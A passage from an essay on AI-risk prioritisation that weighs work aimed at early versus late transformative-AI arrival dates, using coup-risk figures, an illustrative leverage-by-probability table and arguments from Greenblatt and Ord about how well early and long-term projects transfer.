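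Work to prevent coups is an important exception, even on Taylor's own figures. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage in the 2027 scenario and a 35% chance in 2045, and puts the risk of a coup, if it does, at 22% and 7%. The overall risk of an American coup is therefore

0.85 × 0.22 ≈ 19% in 2027, and 0.35 × 0.07 ≈ 2.5% in 2045.

A safeguard that stopped a tenth of these coups would prevent more than seven times as much risk in 2027 as in 2045. A somewhat better chance of avoiding takeover in 2045 could not outweigh that difference.

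Some other plans are clearly better suited to either an early or a late transition. Money invested in today's leading AI companies is most useful if they are still ahead when the transition comes, and detailed plans based on existing safety techniques will help most if nobody has time to invent better ones. Teaching school pupils about AI risk, supporting candidates for state office and building a safety research community in China all need more time to have an effect.

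### Weighting leverage by probability

A person choosing between dates has to multiply her leverage at each date by the probability of that date. The table's probabilities and risk reductions are invented, and its values of the future are rounded from Taylor's. One unit of risk reduction might be a millionth of a percentage point.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
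| Value of a future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Researcher's risk reduction | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Researcher's leverage | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Leverage × probability | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Large funder's risk reduction | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Large funder's leverage | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Leverage × probability | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The researcher should plan for 2027 even though 2035 is twice as likely, while the funder should plan for 2035. If the chance of 2027 fell to 15% and the chance of 2035 rose to 60%, the researcher's figures would become 0.16 for 2027 and 0.24 for 2035, and she should switch to planning for 2035. Forecasts have moved by more than that within a year.

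These rows count work for each date as useless at the others, which it rarely is. In a comment on Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late dates transfers less well. A monitoring technique finished in 2027 will still be available in 2035, but one finished in 2033 cannot help in 2027. If the researcher's early work kept 40% of the value of work designed for 2035, that would add 0.08 to her 0.26. However, the technique might not suit the AI systems of 2035 if companies were by then building them in a completely different way.

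*Broad Timelines*, which Ord wrote in March 2026, makes the case for longer projects. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and gave a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. More generally, if a long project would do k times as much good as a quick one, it is still the better choice when the chance p that AI arrives first is below

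1 − 1/k.

That limit is 50% for a project worth twice as much and 90% for one worth ten times as much. Someone who expects AI in 2027 could still reasonably reject Ord's book, but would need to be very confident before passing up a rare chance to found an important institution. Ord accepts that quick work on a neglected problem can also be worth more now than later, so a long project has to meet a higher standard.

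Greenblatt and Ord mainly disagree about how people who already work on AI risk divide their effort. Ord suspects that these people are betting on an early transition rather than just insuring against one. Another commenter replies that they still put too little effort into early dates, because many study problems they could not solve in time and few try to delay AI. Nobody has a full count of this work, so both claims are hard to check. Greenblatt and Ord could also both be right about different groups, since Ord says governments pay far too little attention to the possibility that AI will come soon.

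Different people can prepare for different arrival dates. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares AI to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later, and different residents can work on each. A civil servant with a good chance of running a ministry in 2036 should not necessarily resign to write briefings for 2027. If AI arrives before she gets the post, she will regret the years she spent on her career, but that would not show she made the wrong choice.

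The arrival date also depends partly on what people do. Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be 31% to 56% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, and that takeover would probably be less likely. But these estimates compare worlds where AI arrives at different dates for many reasons. MacAskill and Taylor expect slower progress after a late arrival partly because a late date would suggest that AI is hard to improve, and a treaty that delayed AI would not make it harder to improve. The treaty would give governments eight more years to prepare, but they could still face the sudden acceleration that makes the 2027 scenario dangerous.
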